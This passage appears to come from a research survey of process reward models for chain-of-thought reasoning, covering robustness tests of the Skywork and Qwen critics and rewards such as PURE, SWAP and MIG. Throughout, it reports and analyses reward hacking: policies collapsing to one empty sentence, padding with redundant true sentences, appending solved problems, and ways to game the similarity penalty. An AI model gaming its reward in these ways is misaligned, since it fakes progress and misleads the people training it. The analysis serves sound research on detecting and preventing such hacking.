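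Some datasets have no separate label for inherited errors. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first error, so the faulty school total would disappear from the data. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, labels a later step wrong if it uses a false result to advance the argument, but can accept a step that only restates the result. If a critic trains only on data that stops at the first error, its scores for later steps may be unreliable.

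### When a premise link is wrong

Larger models usually find the right premises but also add unnecessary ones. On MATH, GPT-4o found about 90 percent of the reference premises, and about 69 percent of the premises it listed were in the reference. Smaller models missed more premises, and Qwen 2.5 7B found 60 percent.

A missing link can cause two opposite mistakes. If the model leaves out the books step when it lists the premises of the total, it may reject a correct total because the source of the 10 is missing. If the books step is wrong, the same omission may keep the program from marking the total as inheriting its error. The risk grows with the number of premises. If a model finds each link with probability 0.9 and its misses are independent, it finds all three premises of a step only 73 percent of the time.

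An extra premise can cause a false alarm, because the program that finds inherited errors treats every link as a real dependency. If the model wrongly links a correct pens step to a faulty books step, the program will mark the pens step as inheriting an error. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that an extra premise does no harm because the step can still be verified, which is true of the consistency check but not of the search for inherited errors.

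Still, wrong links had little effect on the larger models' accuracy in these tests. When Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the extracted premises with the reference ones, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. GPT-4o gained 3.5 points on MetaMathQA but lost 1.1 on GSM8K. Wrong links may affect smaller models more. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on correct MATH solutions fell from 90.6 to 51.0 percent when it used its own premises, though the paper does not show how much of this drop came from bad links rather than bad checking.

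Asking about each pair of steps separately does not solve the problem. For correct GSM8K solutions, it raised the share of premises that GPT-4o found from 93.7 to 99.0 percent but lowered the share of its links that were right from 89.4 to 75.3 percent. The model often linked a step to the premises of its premises. The number of questions also grows with the square of the chain's length. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) instead prompts a model to give each link a confidence score from 0 to 1 and to leave out links below 0.3. A verifier could use these scores to treat an error inherited through a doubtful link as a possible error.

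### Following the whole graph

Premise links can also identify steps that do not contribute to the answer. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), which trains models on logic problems, builds a graph of the original premises and the conclusions a model generates. It then works backwards from the final conclusion to collect everything that conclusion depends on. Suppose the school's solution included the true statement that the pens cost 2 more than the books. The total does not depend on this statement, so the statement would fall outside the set. This method tests directly for redundancy, provided the model declares its dependencies accurately.

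Circular reasoning needs a separate check, because a graph whose links can only point to earlier steps cannot contain a loop. In the circular version of the school's bill, "Suppose the total is 22" and the final total are different steps, so the graph shows an ordinary path from one to the other. The verifier still has to detect that the first step is an assumption that was never supported.

In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that extracting exact premises is unreliable in loosely written solutions. Their method lets the user choose how much text to check at once. It can check single statements in formal arithmetic against their direct premises. In ordinary prose, it checks whole paragraphs, supplying all the earlier paragraphs that have passed. It stops at the first error. They report that it significantly outperformed both checking a whole solution at once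 and earlier methods that split the solution up.

However, the method checks the statements only after sorting them so that premises come before conclusions. If the school's solution began with the total, and the graph linked it correctly to the pens and books steps, sorting would move the total back to the end and every check could pass. Sorting is reasonable for deciding whether a set of statements contains a sound argument, but as a reward, the method would give a policy no reason to write the steps in a workable order. To penalise a broken order, the verifier would have to check the links against the order the policy wrote the steps in.

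## Skywork and Qwen critics: from ignoring the question to rewarding empty answers

The steps of a solution depend on its question as well as on one another. In the school's bill, the pens step takes both of its numbers from the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested critics with parts of their input removed or replaced, and found that two critics from Skywork chose answers almost as well without the question. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model with a critic's score as its only reward. With a critic from Alibaba's Qwen team, the model learned to write one opening sentence and stop, which earned the maximum score.

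The experiments in these two papers show which dependencies a critic responds to and what a policy can learn when the critic misses some of them, but neither paper changes the order of steps.

### Taking away the question or half of the steps

Skywork, a team at the company Kunlun, released its critics in two sizes, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues tested both, along with a process critic and an outcome critic from RLHFlow. For the process critics (PRMs), they used the last step's score as the score for the whole chain.

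The researchers removed the question, the first half of the steps, the last half, or everything except the boxed final answer. They also tested each solution with the wrong question, and with random numbers put into the right one. For the smaller Skywork critic, removing the question generally changed scores the least. Leaving only the final answer changed them much more, so the critic does use the steps. But the researchers measured the absolute size of each change, so their results can't show whether a critic raised or lowered the score of a solution with half its steps missing.

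Xu and colleagues also checked whether the critic still ranked solutions in the same order. They gave it between 4 and 32 solutions to each problem and calculated the rank correlation between its original and new scores. The ranking changed least when they removed the question, whatever the number of solutions. It changed considerably more when they removed the first half of the steps, and giving the critic the wrong question also changed the ranking.

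The table shows how these changes affected best-of-N selection, measured as average accuracy in percent on four sets of mathematics problems. The Skywork critics chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, and the RLHFlow critics chose among 8 from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Two published averages for Skywork-7B do not match the results they summarise, so the table uses recalculated values of 65.5 (published as 64.5) with the last half removed and 64.5 (published as 64.7) with the wrong question.

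| What the critic reads | Skywork-1.5B | Skywork-7B | RLHFlow PRM | RLHFlow ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic used | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Last half of steps removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Wrong question | 65.4 | 64.5 | 23.2 | 24.0 |

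Without the question, the Skywork critics lost at most 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues also call the loss minor for the RLHFlow critics, but the RLHFlow outcome critic lost 3 points, about as much as it lost when half of the steps were removed.

A small loss does not necessarily mean that a critic is faulty. All the candidates answer the same question, and their steps usually repeat its facts. For example, "Four pens at 3 each cost 12" includes both the quantity and the price. The question is mainly needed to catch solutions that misread it, and a specialised mathematics model probably misreads questions less often than a small general one.

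The drop in accuracy with the wrong question is harder to interpret, though the paper treats it as evidence that critics value consistency over understanding. If none of the candidates answers the question shown, a good critic should give them all low scores, and choosing the highest should work no better than chance. The RLHFlow critics come close to this, with accuracy slightly below that of the model without a critic. Skywork-1.5B keeps about half of its small gain, which suggests that it still rewards solutions that look internally sound even when they answer a different question.

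Both Skywork critics lost about a point of accuracy when the first half of the steps was removed, leaving later steps without their prerequisites. Their last-step scores therefore use information from earlier steps. The loss does not prove that the critics detected the missing prerequisites, because the removed half may have contained errors that would have helped them reject a solution.

Without the last half of a solution, the critic has to judge unfinished work with no answer, and Skywork-1.5B lost nearly all of its gain. The paper describes the wrong question as the most damaging change for both Skywork critics, but with 16 solutions, removing the last half hurt Skywork-1.5B more.

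In the paper, "question shuffling" means exchanging questions between solutions. The experiments disrupt the reasoning by removing steps, never by moving them, so the paper does not test step order, although the term can suggest that it does.

### Edits that should and should not matter

Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of change to solutions from ProcessBench. Four kinds preserve the meaning and should not change the score, while the other four should usually lower it. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and people reviewed those that changed a score by more than 0.5.

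The table gives the average change in the chain score, with the standard deviation in brackets. The chain score is the minimum step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the last step score for Skywork-7B.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
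| Wrong question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption added to a step | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

The reordering here is very mild. In the paper's example, the original step is that Josh has two apples and got two more, so he has four. The edited step gives the total first and adds "since he had 2 apples and got two more". Both parts stay in one step, the word "since" marks the reason, and a critic that scores at the end of the step has processed both parts. The tiny changes in score are therefore appropriate, but they don't show what would happen if a total moved ahead of the steps that calculate its parts.

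Qwen's critic reacts strongly when numbers in the question clash with those in the solution, but hardly at all when the question is removed. This resembles the results on PRMBench, where PRMs caught contradictions much more often than missing prerequisites. By contrast, removing the question lowers the Skywork critic's score as much as substituting the wrong question does, and slightly more than adding a false assumption.

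Some of the difference between the critics may come from how the experiment pools their step scores. If a chain with a false assumption has step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, taking the minimum gives 0.2, while taking the last score gives 0.9. The two critics' scores also have different meanings, since Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork's as estimates of eventual success. In their example of a false assumption, the added sentence supposes that two numbers are greater than 20. If the later steps don't use that assumption and the answer is still right, an estimate of eventual success should barely fall, but a critic that judges whether every step is valid should still give the assumption a low score.

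The main text and the appendix give conflicting accounts of how the critics respond to a wrong question. According to the main text, Skywork reliably lowers its score, most often by about 0.8, while Qwen's critic largely misses the mismatch. In the appendix, Qwen's critic reacts more strongly on average than Skywork. With a mean change of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15 percent of Skywork's scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more, so the two accounts cannot both be right.

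The paper's accounts of false assumptions also conflict. According to a caption in the appendix, Qwen's critic misses them, but the table in the same appendix shows an average fall of 0.78. Since a score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most 1, no more than 22 percent of the chains can have kept their original score. The main text describes a split, with many scores falling by 1 and others barely moving, which fits the table better. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the claim that the two critics have opposite blind spots is weak. The finding that rewording hardly matters is much firmer, because the text and the table agree on it.

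### Training on the critic's score alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with the critic's chain score as the only reward. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several solutions to the same problem and makes the policy more likely to write those that score above the group's average. One run used Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter critic, which is smaller than the one in the editing tests, and the other used Qwen's 7-billion-parameter critic.

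With Skywork's critic, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 3 to 4 percent. The policy learned to write elaborate solutions that were nearly always wrong. The abstract gives a reward above 0.9, but only the Qwen run clearly reached that level.

To find out how much of the reward came from style, the researchers had the trained policy solve problems from AIME 2025, then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions had an average score of 0.246, compared with 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared was:

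(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43 percent

The other 57 percent remained after rephrasing, but it is not evidence of better reasoning, because the policy could have gained it with any content that the critic scored highly, including wrong calculations that looked relevant. Rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions as a control would also strengthen the estimate. If that lowered their scores too, some of the 0.169 would reflect the rephrasing itself.

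In the editing tests, rephrasing had lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02. The larger drop after training may be partly due to the smaller critic, but it also suggests that training can expose stylistic weaknesses that seldom matter in ordinary solutions. Similarly, a critic whose scores stay fairly stable when researchers reorder the steps of existing chains might still reward an unusual order that only training would uncover.

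With Qwen's critic, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The high score is reasonable because the sentence contains no mistake, and Zhang and colleagues meant their critic to judge whether a step is correct, not whether the solution will succeed. The problem is treating it as the score of a complete answer.

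Taking the minimum makes this worse, because adding a step can never raise it:

min(r₁, …, rₙ, rₙ₊₁) ≤ min(r₁, …, rₙ)

Suppose the opening sentence scores 0.99 and the three steps of the school's bill score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The full solution then gets a reward of 0.8 if the critic takes the minimum of the scores, about 0.68 if it takes the product, and 0.91 if it takes the mean. Stopping after the opening sentence gets 0.99 in all three cases. A policy that is likely to make mistakes has the most to gain from stopping early.

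Zhang and colleagues' step labels also favour empty openings. Their "hard" Monte Carlo labels count a step as correct if any of eight continuations reaches the right answer. If a model solves a problem 30 percent of the time after an empty opening, that opening would get a positive label with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 percent. A "soft" label, which records the proportion of successful continuations, would be about 0.3. Hard labels worked considerably better than soft ones once the team had filtered its data, so they may well be suited to finding errors but poor at measuring progress.

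Skywork's critic should in principle be less vulnerable to empty answers, because its forecast of success should be low when a weak model has only said it will begin. But the two runs differ in the critic's size, its training and the pooling rule, so we cannot tell which difference caused the collapse. Training on the minimum step score does not always lead to collapse, since in the medical experiment described earlier it kept accuracy above the untrained model's.

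### Do the critics see only local features?

Tiwari and colleagues say both failures occur because critics detect local features, such as fluency and the correctness of a step, but miss global properties, such as logical validity and progress towards a solution. The empty answer fits this explanation well, because nothing in it is wrong and a critic can detect its failure only by checking whether the whole response solves the problem.

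*R-PRM* (2025) gives another example. A solution that should have tested numbers in ascending order skipped 19, and the next step relied on the omission. Qwen's critic gave that next step a score of 0.99. R-PRM, which writes an analysis of the earlier steps before scoring, carried out the missing check and gave the step 0.05. This is a single case chosen to illustrate the paper's own method, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

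However, if "local" means that a critic reads each step by itself, it is hard to explain why Qwen's critic lowered its scores by 0.85 on average when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. It can only have done so by comparing the two. As on PRMBench, it seems to detect conflicts more easily than it detects that something is missing. This explanation is still incomplete, because the critic's scores changed less when the question was entirely wrong than when only its numbers were altered, and Skywork's results do not fit it.

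*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) also offers some direct evidence about fluency and formatting. The team used Qwen's critic to choose the best of five continuations at each step. This helped most of the ordinary mathematical models tested, in some cases raising accuracy by more than 70 percent in relative terms. For three reasoning models, which write long passages of thought before answering, accuracy fell in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 24 to 41.5 percent.

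They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the critic's internal activations into separate features. They identified 50 that were more active on text from reasoning models than on other solutions. Forty responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and special characters, and ten to mathematical content or the structure of a solution.

The 80 percent figure does not prove that the critic scores formatting instead of mathematics. The researchers picked features for how well they distinguish two kinds of text, which differ obviously in formatting, and not for their effect on the score. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. For reasoning models, a simple linear formula could predict much of the variation in the critic's scores from its second layer, before much processing, whereas for ordinary solutions the early layers predicted almost nothing. This suggests that the critic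 uses superficial cues, although it is still a correlation. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) selects features more directly related to reward hacking by comparing a critic's activations on hacked and normal solutions. In Math-Shepherd, it found features whose average activity differed clearly between the two.

Another possible cause is the training data. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal (2026) argues that step labels are mostly positive, and that PRMs trained on them learn to reward fluency and local plausibility. Agrawal proposes taking wrong steps that received high scores and reusing them as difficult negative examples. This could help against Skywork's polished but wrong solutions. It would be less useful against the empty answer, because the opening sentence is not a wrong step, and a critic trained on perfectly balanced labels could still call it correct.

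### Hard problems, a small policy and no reward for answers

The training experiment was likely to fail because a policy with 1.5 billion parameters would have produced very few correct solutions for any critic to reward. *ScalePRM* reports that even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is more than four times as large, scored 10 percent on AIME 2024.

GRPO can amplify this problem because it usually divides each solution's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a policy writes sixteen wrong solutions, fifteen scoring 0.10 and one, in a more impressive style, scoring 0.15. The stylish solution gets a normalised advantage of 3.87. It would get the same advantage if it had scored 1.0, so a trivial preference for style can have as much influence as a large difference in quality.

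*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write code for graphics processors, reports this effect in practice. When the model could not write a working program, solutions that cheated were likely to be the only ones with a positive reward, and normalisation reinforced them disproportionately. The researchers switched from a model with 7 billion parameters to a more capable one with 32 billion, but they still saw reward hacking and had to add stricter checks.

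Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here because the problems are so hard. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Because accuracy started near zero, Skywork's run can hardly show whether training damaged a skill the policy already had, though it can show that reward rose without better answers. The Qwen run is more informative because the output shows what went wrong: the policy writes the same sentence for every problem, so it would fail on easy problems too.

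It is less certain whether a stronger policy would have found the empty answer. *ScalePRM* also trained a policy without checking answers, but with 7 billion parameters and 17,000 problems, and its results show that training on a critic's score alone can work. Before reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 34.5 percent on six mathematics tests. Training with a critic that writes out its judgement raised this to 47.4 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for training on checked answers. On AIME 2024, the critic-trained policy improved from 3.3 to 30 percent.

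But *ScalePRM* also rewarded only solutions with exactly one marked answer, one boxed expression and nothing afterwards, so an opening sentence with no answer would have earned zero. Without these rules, the policy appended unrelated problems that it had already solved, and the critic gave full marks for solving the wrong problem. Accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. The larger policy and broader set of problems had not prevented reward hacking.

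Including step scores in the reward gave the policy more ways to exploit it. When part of the reward was the proportion of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many small ones. Under a different formula, it put the whole solution into a single step, since one correct step out of one earned full marks. The second result resembles what happened with Qwen's critic, except that the policy here compressed its solution instead of abandoning it.

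Rewarding correct answers would remove the advantage of an empty response. *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) adjusts a PRM's scores according to whether the answer was right and adds them as a bonus during GRPO. A model trained this way solved 74.9 percent of MATH-500, compared with 69.7 percent for one trained on answers alone. On problems from the AMC 2023 competition, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. Step scores can therefore add useful information when the reward also depends on answers.

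Adding an answer reward to Tiwari and colleagues' experiment might still have changed little at first. A policy this weak would usually get every solution to an AIME problem wrong. All the solutions would then get the same answer reward, and the critic's reward alone would determine which ones GRPO reinforces. Withholding the critic's reward from any response without an answer would stop the one-sentence reply immediately, but the policy could still satisfy this rule with a confident wrong answer. Testing the same policy on problems it sometimes solves, with and without an answer reward, would separate the effect of weak critics from the effect of a difficult task.

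## Scoring each sentence alone: correct steps that add nothing

The one-sentence answer that earned full marks from Qwen's critic contained no mistake but did nothing to solve the problem. A policy can exploit the same weakness with a long answer if the critic checks each sentence for truth without reading the others. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions about a supplied passage, and during training one model filled its reasoning with true sentences that repeated earlier ones.

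Nie and colleagues added a repetition penalty, which makes the reward sensitive to redundancy but not to whether one step follows from another. Two other methods from 2026 reward a step only if it makes the correct answer more likely than it was at any earlier point in the chain.

### A detector that reads one sentence at a time

A sentence is faithful if the passage supports it. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, 67.4 percent of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B were faithful, but only 6 percent of its reasoning chains were faithful in every sentence. Rewarding only the answer can reinforce chains that contain unfaithful sentences, so Nie and colleagues reward the sentences too.

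Their method splits the chain into sentences and gives each one, with the passage, to HHEM-2.1, a hallucination detector from the company Vectara. Vectara's *HHEM v2* explains that detectors in this family take a pair of texts and return a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the texts are more likely to agree. In the sample code for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, the prompt contains only a premise and a hypothesis. Here the passage is the premise and the sentence is the hypothesis, so the detector never receives the rest of the chain.

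If the final answer is wrong, every token (a word or part of a word) in the chain gets a reward of −1. If it is right, tokens in faithful sentences get 1 and tokens in unfaithful sentences get −1.

Suppose the passage is the school's price list and order. To accept "The total is 22", the detector would have to derive the total from the prices in one step, because it cannot use the pens and books steps. It may therefore mark a sound conclusion as unsupported when reaching it takes several steps, much as conclusions lowered ROSCOE's faithfulness scores. On 200 human-annotated responses, the detector had 86 percent precision and 83 percent recall.

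An earlier method, from Li and Ng's *The Hallucination Dilemma* (2025), has the same limitation. It scores a sentence 1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it, then adds the mean of these scores to the reward for a correct answer. Reordering the sentences cannot change that mean, and padding can raise it, as in EST-PRM. The training rule also reinforces supported sentences in solutions with below-average rewards, whereas Nie and colleagues penalise the whole chain when the answer is wrong.

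### Many true sentences, no comparison

With sentence rewards, Nie and colleagues found that the policy wrote steps that were "correct yet provide no information gain". In their example, the DeepSeek model has to determine whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. It writes at least seven times that Henri Colpi directed *Codine*, and repeatedly adds that this "aligns" with the information provided. It mentions the years 1921 for Colpi and 1955 for Ringo Lam, who directed *Wild City*, but never compares them.

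Under this reward, repeating a sentence is safer than making a new inference. Suppose the final answer will be right either way, and the detector accepts a new inference with probability 0.9. The expected reward for the inference is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Repeating a sentence that the detector reliably accepts gives a reward of 1.

The paper leaves unclear how common the behaviour was. It gives one example and does not compare the number of redundant sentences with and without the penalty. During training, its similarity check detected repetition at rates of 15.5 percent for the DeepSeek model, 11.1 percent for Qwen3-0.6B and 9.8 percent for Qwen3-1.7B, but the check can also flag useful sentences that resemble earlier ones.

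A similar failure appeared in a model that writes critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes rewarding such a model for matching human critiques.

In this 2026 paper, the model learned to repeat the same critique, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. In response, the researchers had the similarity judge check for repeated arguments first.

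### Penalising the closest match

To discourage repetition, Nie and colleagues use an embedding model to find each sentence's most similar predecessor, which they call its anchor. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the detector accepts the sentence, they treat it as redundant. The penalty grows each time the chain returns to the same anchor. Leaving aside a separate penalty for repeated phrases, the reward for a redundant sentence is:

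reward = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × L)

L is the number of redundant sentences so far with that anchor, including the current one. Five successive paraphrases of one sentence would get 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

A simpler rule would count every earlier sentence above the similarity threshold, but this can penalize a long chain for using similar wording. Suppose a bill has six items, and the model works out each price in an almost identical sentence. The sixth sentence resembles the previous five, so its reward falls to 0 even though it gives a new price. The anchor rule reduces the reward less if the sentences have different anchors, but just as much if they all most resemble the first.

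Among chains of more than 500 tokens that triggered a penalty, the simpler rule gave a larger penalty than the anchor rule 71 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for chains of all lengths. The simpler rule therefore penalizes long chains more heavily, but these figures don't show that the extra penalties were undeserved. On NewsQA, answer faithfulness was 80.8 percent with the anchor rule and 80.0 percent with the simpler one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

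A policy could also exploit the anchor rule by repeatedly rewording its last sentence. If each paraphrase most resembles the one just before it, every sentence has a new anchor, so L stays at 1, the penalty never grows and each paraphrase earns 0.8.

Even a reward of 0 can encourage repetition, because training compares each token's reward with the average across all sampled solutions to the question. Suppose three quarters of the tokens belong to wrong answers and get −1, while the rest average 0.6. The overall average is then −0.6, so a fully penalised repeat, with a reward of 0, is 0.6 above average, and training makes it more likely.

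### What the repair restores

Nie and colleagues trained on 8,000 examples from two sets of questions that require combining facts, then tested on five question-answering datasets: SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each cell below gives average answer faithfulness, then average accuracy, both in percent. Accuracy is an F1 score for overlap with the reference answer.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Li and Ng's method | Nie and colleagues' method |
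|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 69.5 / 54.2 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

The paper reports average gains of 7.29 percent in accuracy and 1.73 percent in faithfulness over the best competing method. These appear to be relative gains, equivalent to about 4.4 and 1.3 percentage points.

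The similarity penalty accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Removing it lowered the DeepSeek model's faithfulness to 77.9 percent and its accuracy to 61.1 percent. Without the penalty for repeated phrases, faithfulness was 74.1 percent and accuracy was 54.7 percent.

Removing a third component, resampling, hurt performance most, lowering faithfulness to 67.2 percent and accuracy to 54.3 percent. When the detector finds an unfaithful sentence, resampling cuts the chain just before it and has the policy write a new continuation. Training then favours whichever continuation earns the higher reward. This comparison can reflect how a sentence affects the rest of the solution, which the detector's score for that sentence cannot.

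None of this checks whether the steps are in a workable order. If the three lines of the school's bill differ enough to avoid the similarity penalty, they get the same sentence rewards in all six orders. The penalty would apply to a second statement of the pens' price, but not to a total placed before its parts or to a missing step for the books.

The paper's main measure of reasoning quality has the same limitation, because a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged each sentence separately against the passage. On NewsQA, the share of unfaithful sentences in the DeepSeek model's chains with correct answers fell from 21.0 to 7.5 percent. This is good evidence that the chains made fewer false or unsupported claims, but not that their steps were better connected.

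Nie and colleagues trace dependencies in their analysis but not in their reward. They find the sentence whose removal makes the answer hardest for the model to predict, then repeat the process for that sentence until they reach the passage. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) criticises this line of research for relying on external knowledge and offering little insight into how errors arise across several steps.

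### Rewarding progress beyond the best earlier step

A critic can measure whether a step makes the correct answer more likely, instead of comparing wording. ReCEval did this with its information gain metric. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) averaged such gains to identify which types of step were faulty, without needing step labels.

Two training methods from 2026 compare each step with the best earlier point in the chain. One is SWAP, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The other is marginal information gain, or MIG, from *Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026). Both first calculate the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after step k:

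ℓₖ = log P(answer | question, steps 1 to k) / number of tokens in the answer

The value before any reasoning is ℓ₀. Both methods then use the same formula for a step's gain:

gain(k) = max(0, ℓₖ − max(ℓ₀, …, ℓₖ₋₁))

The table applies this to a version of the school's bill that restates the pens step. The values of ℓ are invented, and the last column shows the reward after SWAP's length penalty.

| Step | ℓ after the step | Change from previous step | Gain over best earlier point | SWAP reward |
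|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (question only) | −2.0 | | | |
| Pens | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Books | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Pens restated | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.73 |

The total raises ℓ by 1.0, but 0.2 of that only recovers what the restatement lost. If a reward counted every rise and ignored every fall, a policy could collect extra reward by repeatedly writing steps that lower ℓ and then steps that restore it. Comparing ℓ after each step with its highest earlier value removes that incentive.

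The sum of the gains also has a fixed limit. Each gain is the amount by which a step raises the previous best ℓ, so the gains add up to the highest ℓ minus ℓ₀, here −0.1 − (−2.0) = 1.9. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so extra steps cannot push this sum above 2.0, whereas an ordinary sum of positive step scores has no such limit.

### Shorter chains with SWAP

SWAP aims to shorten reasoning without removing the steps that matter. Its target is the median length of the correct solutions sampled for the same problem. A longer solution gets a total penalty P, which SWAP divides among the steps:

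P = λ × (length − target) / target

penalty for step k = P × exp(−(ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁)/τ) / (sum of the same exponential over all steps)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ sets how strongly the penalty favours steps that raise ℓ. The table uses λ = 1, τ = 1 and a solution 50 percent over its target, so P is 0.5. The restatement receives 0.22 of that penalty and the total only 0.07.

Li and colleagues apply the step rewards only to solutions with correct answers and combine them with a reward for the answer. Across six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, SWAP raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 42.3 to 46.5 percent and cut the average length from 9,988 to 4,367 tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 59.5 percent and length halved. Dividing the penalty equally among steps gave the smaller model almost the same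 accuracy, 46.3 percent, but its solutions averaged 5,499 tokens, so the main benefit of targeting weak steps is shorter solutions.

A deletion test supports using the gain to decide which steps to keep. Li and colleagues took 570 correct solutions, deleted a step and had the model write a new continuation. With steps matched by position and length, deleting a high-gain step lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for a low-gain step. The result shows that later reasoning relied more on the high-gain steps, but not that those steps followed from earlier ones.

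SWAP's steps are also chunks of about 350 tokens, so its scores cannot pinpoint a misplaced sentence. Using single sentences as steps lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.5 to 79.3 percent.

### Progress without a check on order

MIG combines its progress reward with rewards for correct answers and formatting, and also trains the policy to imitate its own correct solutions. On the English version of TAL-SCQ5K, a question-answering benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64 percent before training, 62 percent after training on answers alone and 73 percent with MIG. On AIME 2025, the model trained with MIG scored 13.3 percent (four of 30 problems), but it scored zero without the imitation training, so the progress reward alone cannot explain the result.

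MIG gives an unnecessary step no credit, but does not penalise it. In one geometry problem, the model trained with MIG took 19 steps and failed, while the model trained on answers alone took five. The paper attributes the failure to the extra opportunities for arithmetic errors. MIG and SWAP also need a known answer to calculate their gains.

Neither method reliably penalises steps that are out of order. If the school's bill opens with the total, that step can get all the credit, as with StepWiser's labels. If that step raises ℓ straight to −0.1, the gains are 1.9, 0 and 0, which add up to the same sum as in the sound version. MIG applies this sum to the whole chain of reasoning, so both versions get the same progress reward.

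In the paper's own validation on grade-school mathematics problems, tracking the best earlier point added almost nothing once the gains were summed into a single score. The summed gains had a correlation of 0.671 with estimated chances of success, while subtracting ℓ₀ from the final ℓ gave 0.670.

SWAP keeps the step rewards separate, so changing the total does change them, but in the wrong direction. If the solution is too long, the pens and books steps also receive most of the penalty, even though they contain the working that justifies the answer.

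## PURE: training on the sum or the minimum of step scores

Unlike SWAP and MIG, a PRM can score steps without knowing the answer. Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of future rewards, so it adds these scores up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that training on this sum collapsed within 25 updates. Their method, PURE, trains on the lowest step score instead. It matched training on checked answers with about 30 percent as many updates, but it also eventually collapsed when it had no checked answers.

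The sum rewards a policy for adding steps, while the minimum rewards it for leaving them out.

### The first comparison of rules

*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with a single reward at the end of each solution. The reward was the average, product, maximum or minimum of a PRM's step scores. On GSM8K, the maximum worked best, with a relative gain of up to 33 percent, while the average and the minimum made the language model worse. On MATH, every PRM reward lowered accuracy, but an outcome critic raised it by about 18 percent.

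The maximum did best, which is surprising because it gives a solution with one good line and nine wrong ones the same reward as a perfect solution. But the experiment is weak evidence about pooling, because the policy was poor at mathematics and Pan and colleagues used different batch sizes and learning rates for different rules. In side experiments that trained the policy on problems from only one of the two datasets, it solved at most 2.6 percent of either test.

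### Steps added for their scores

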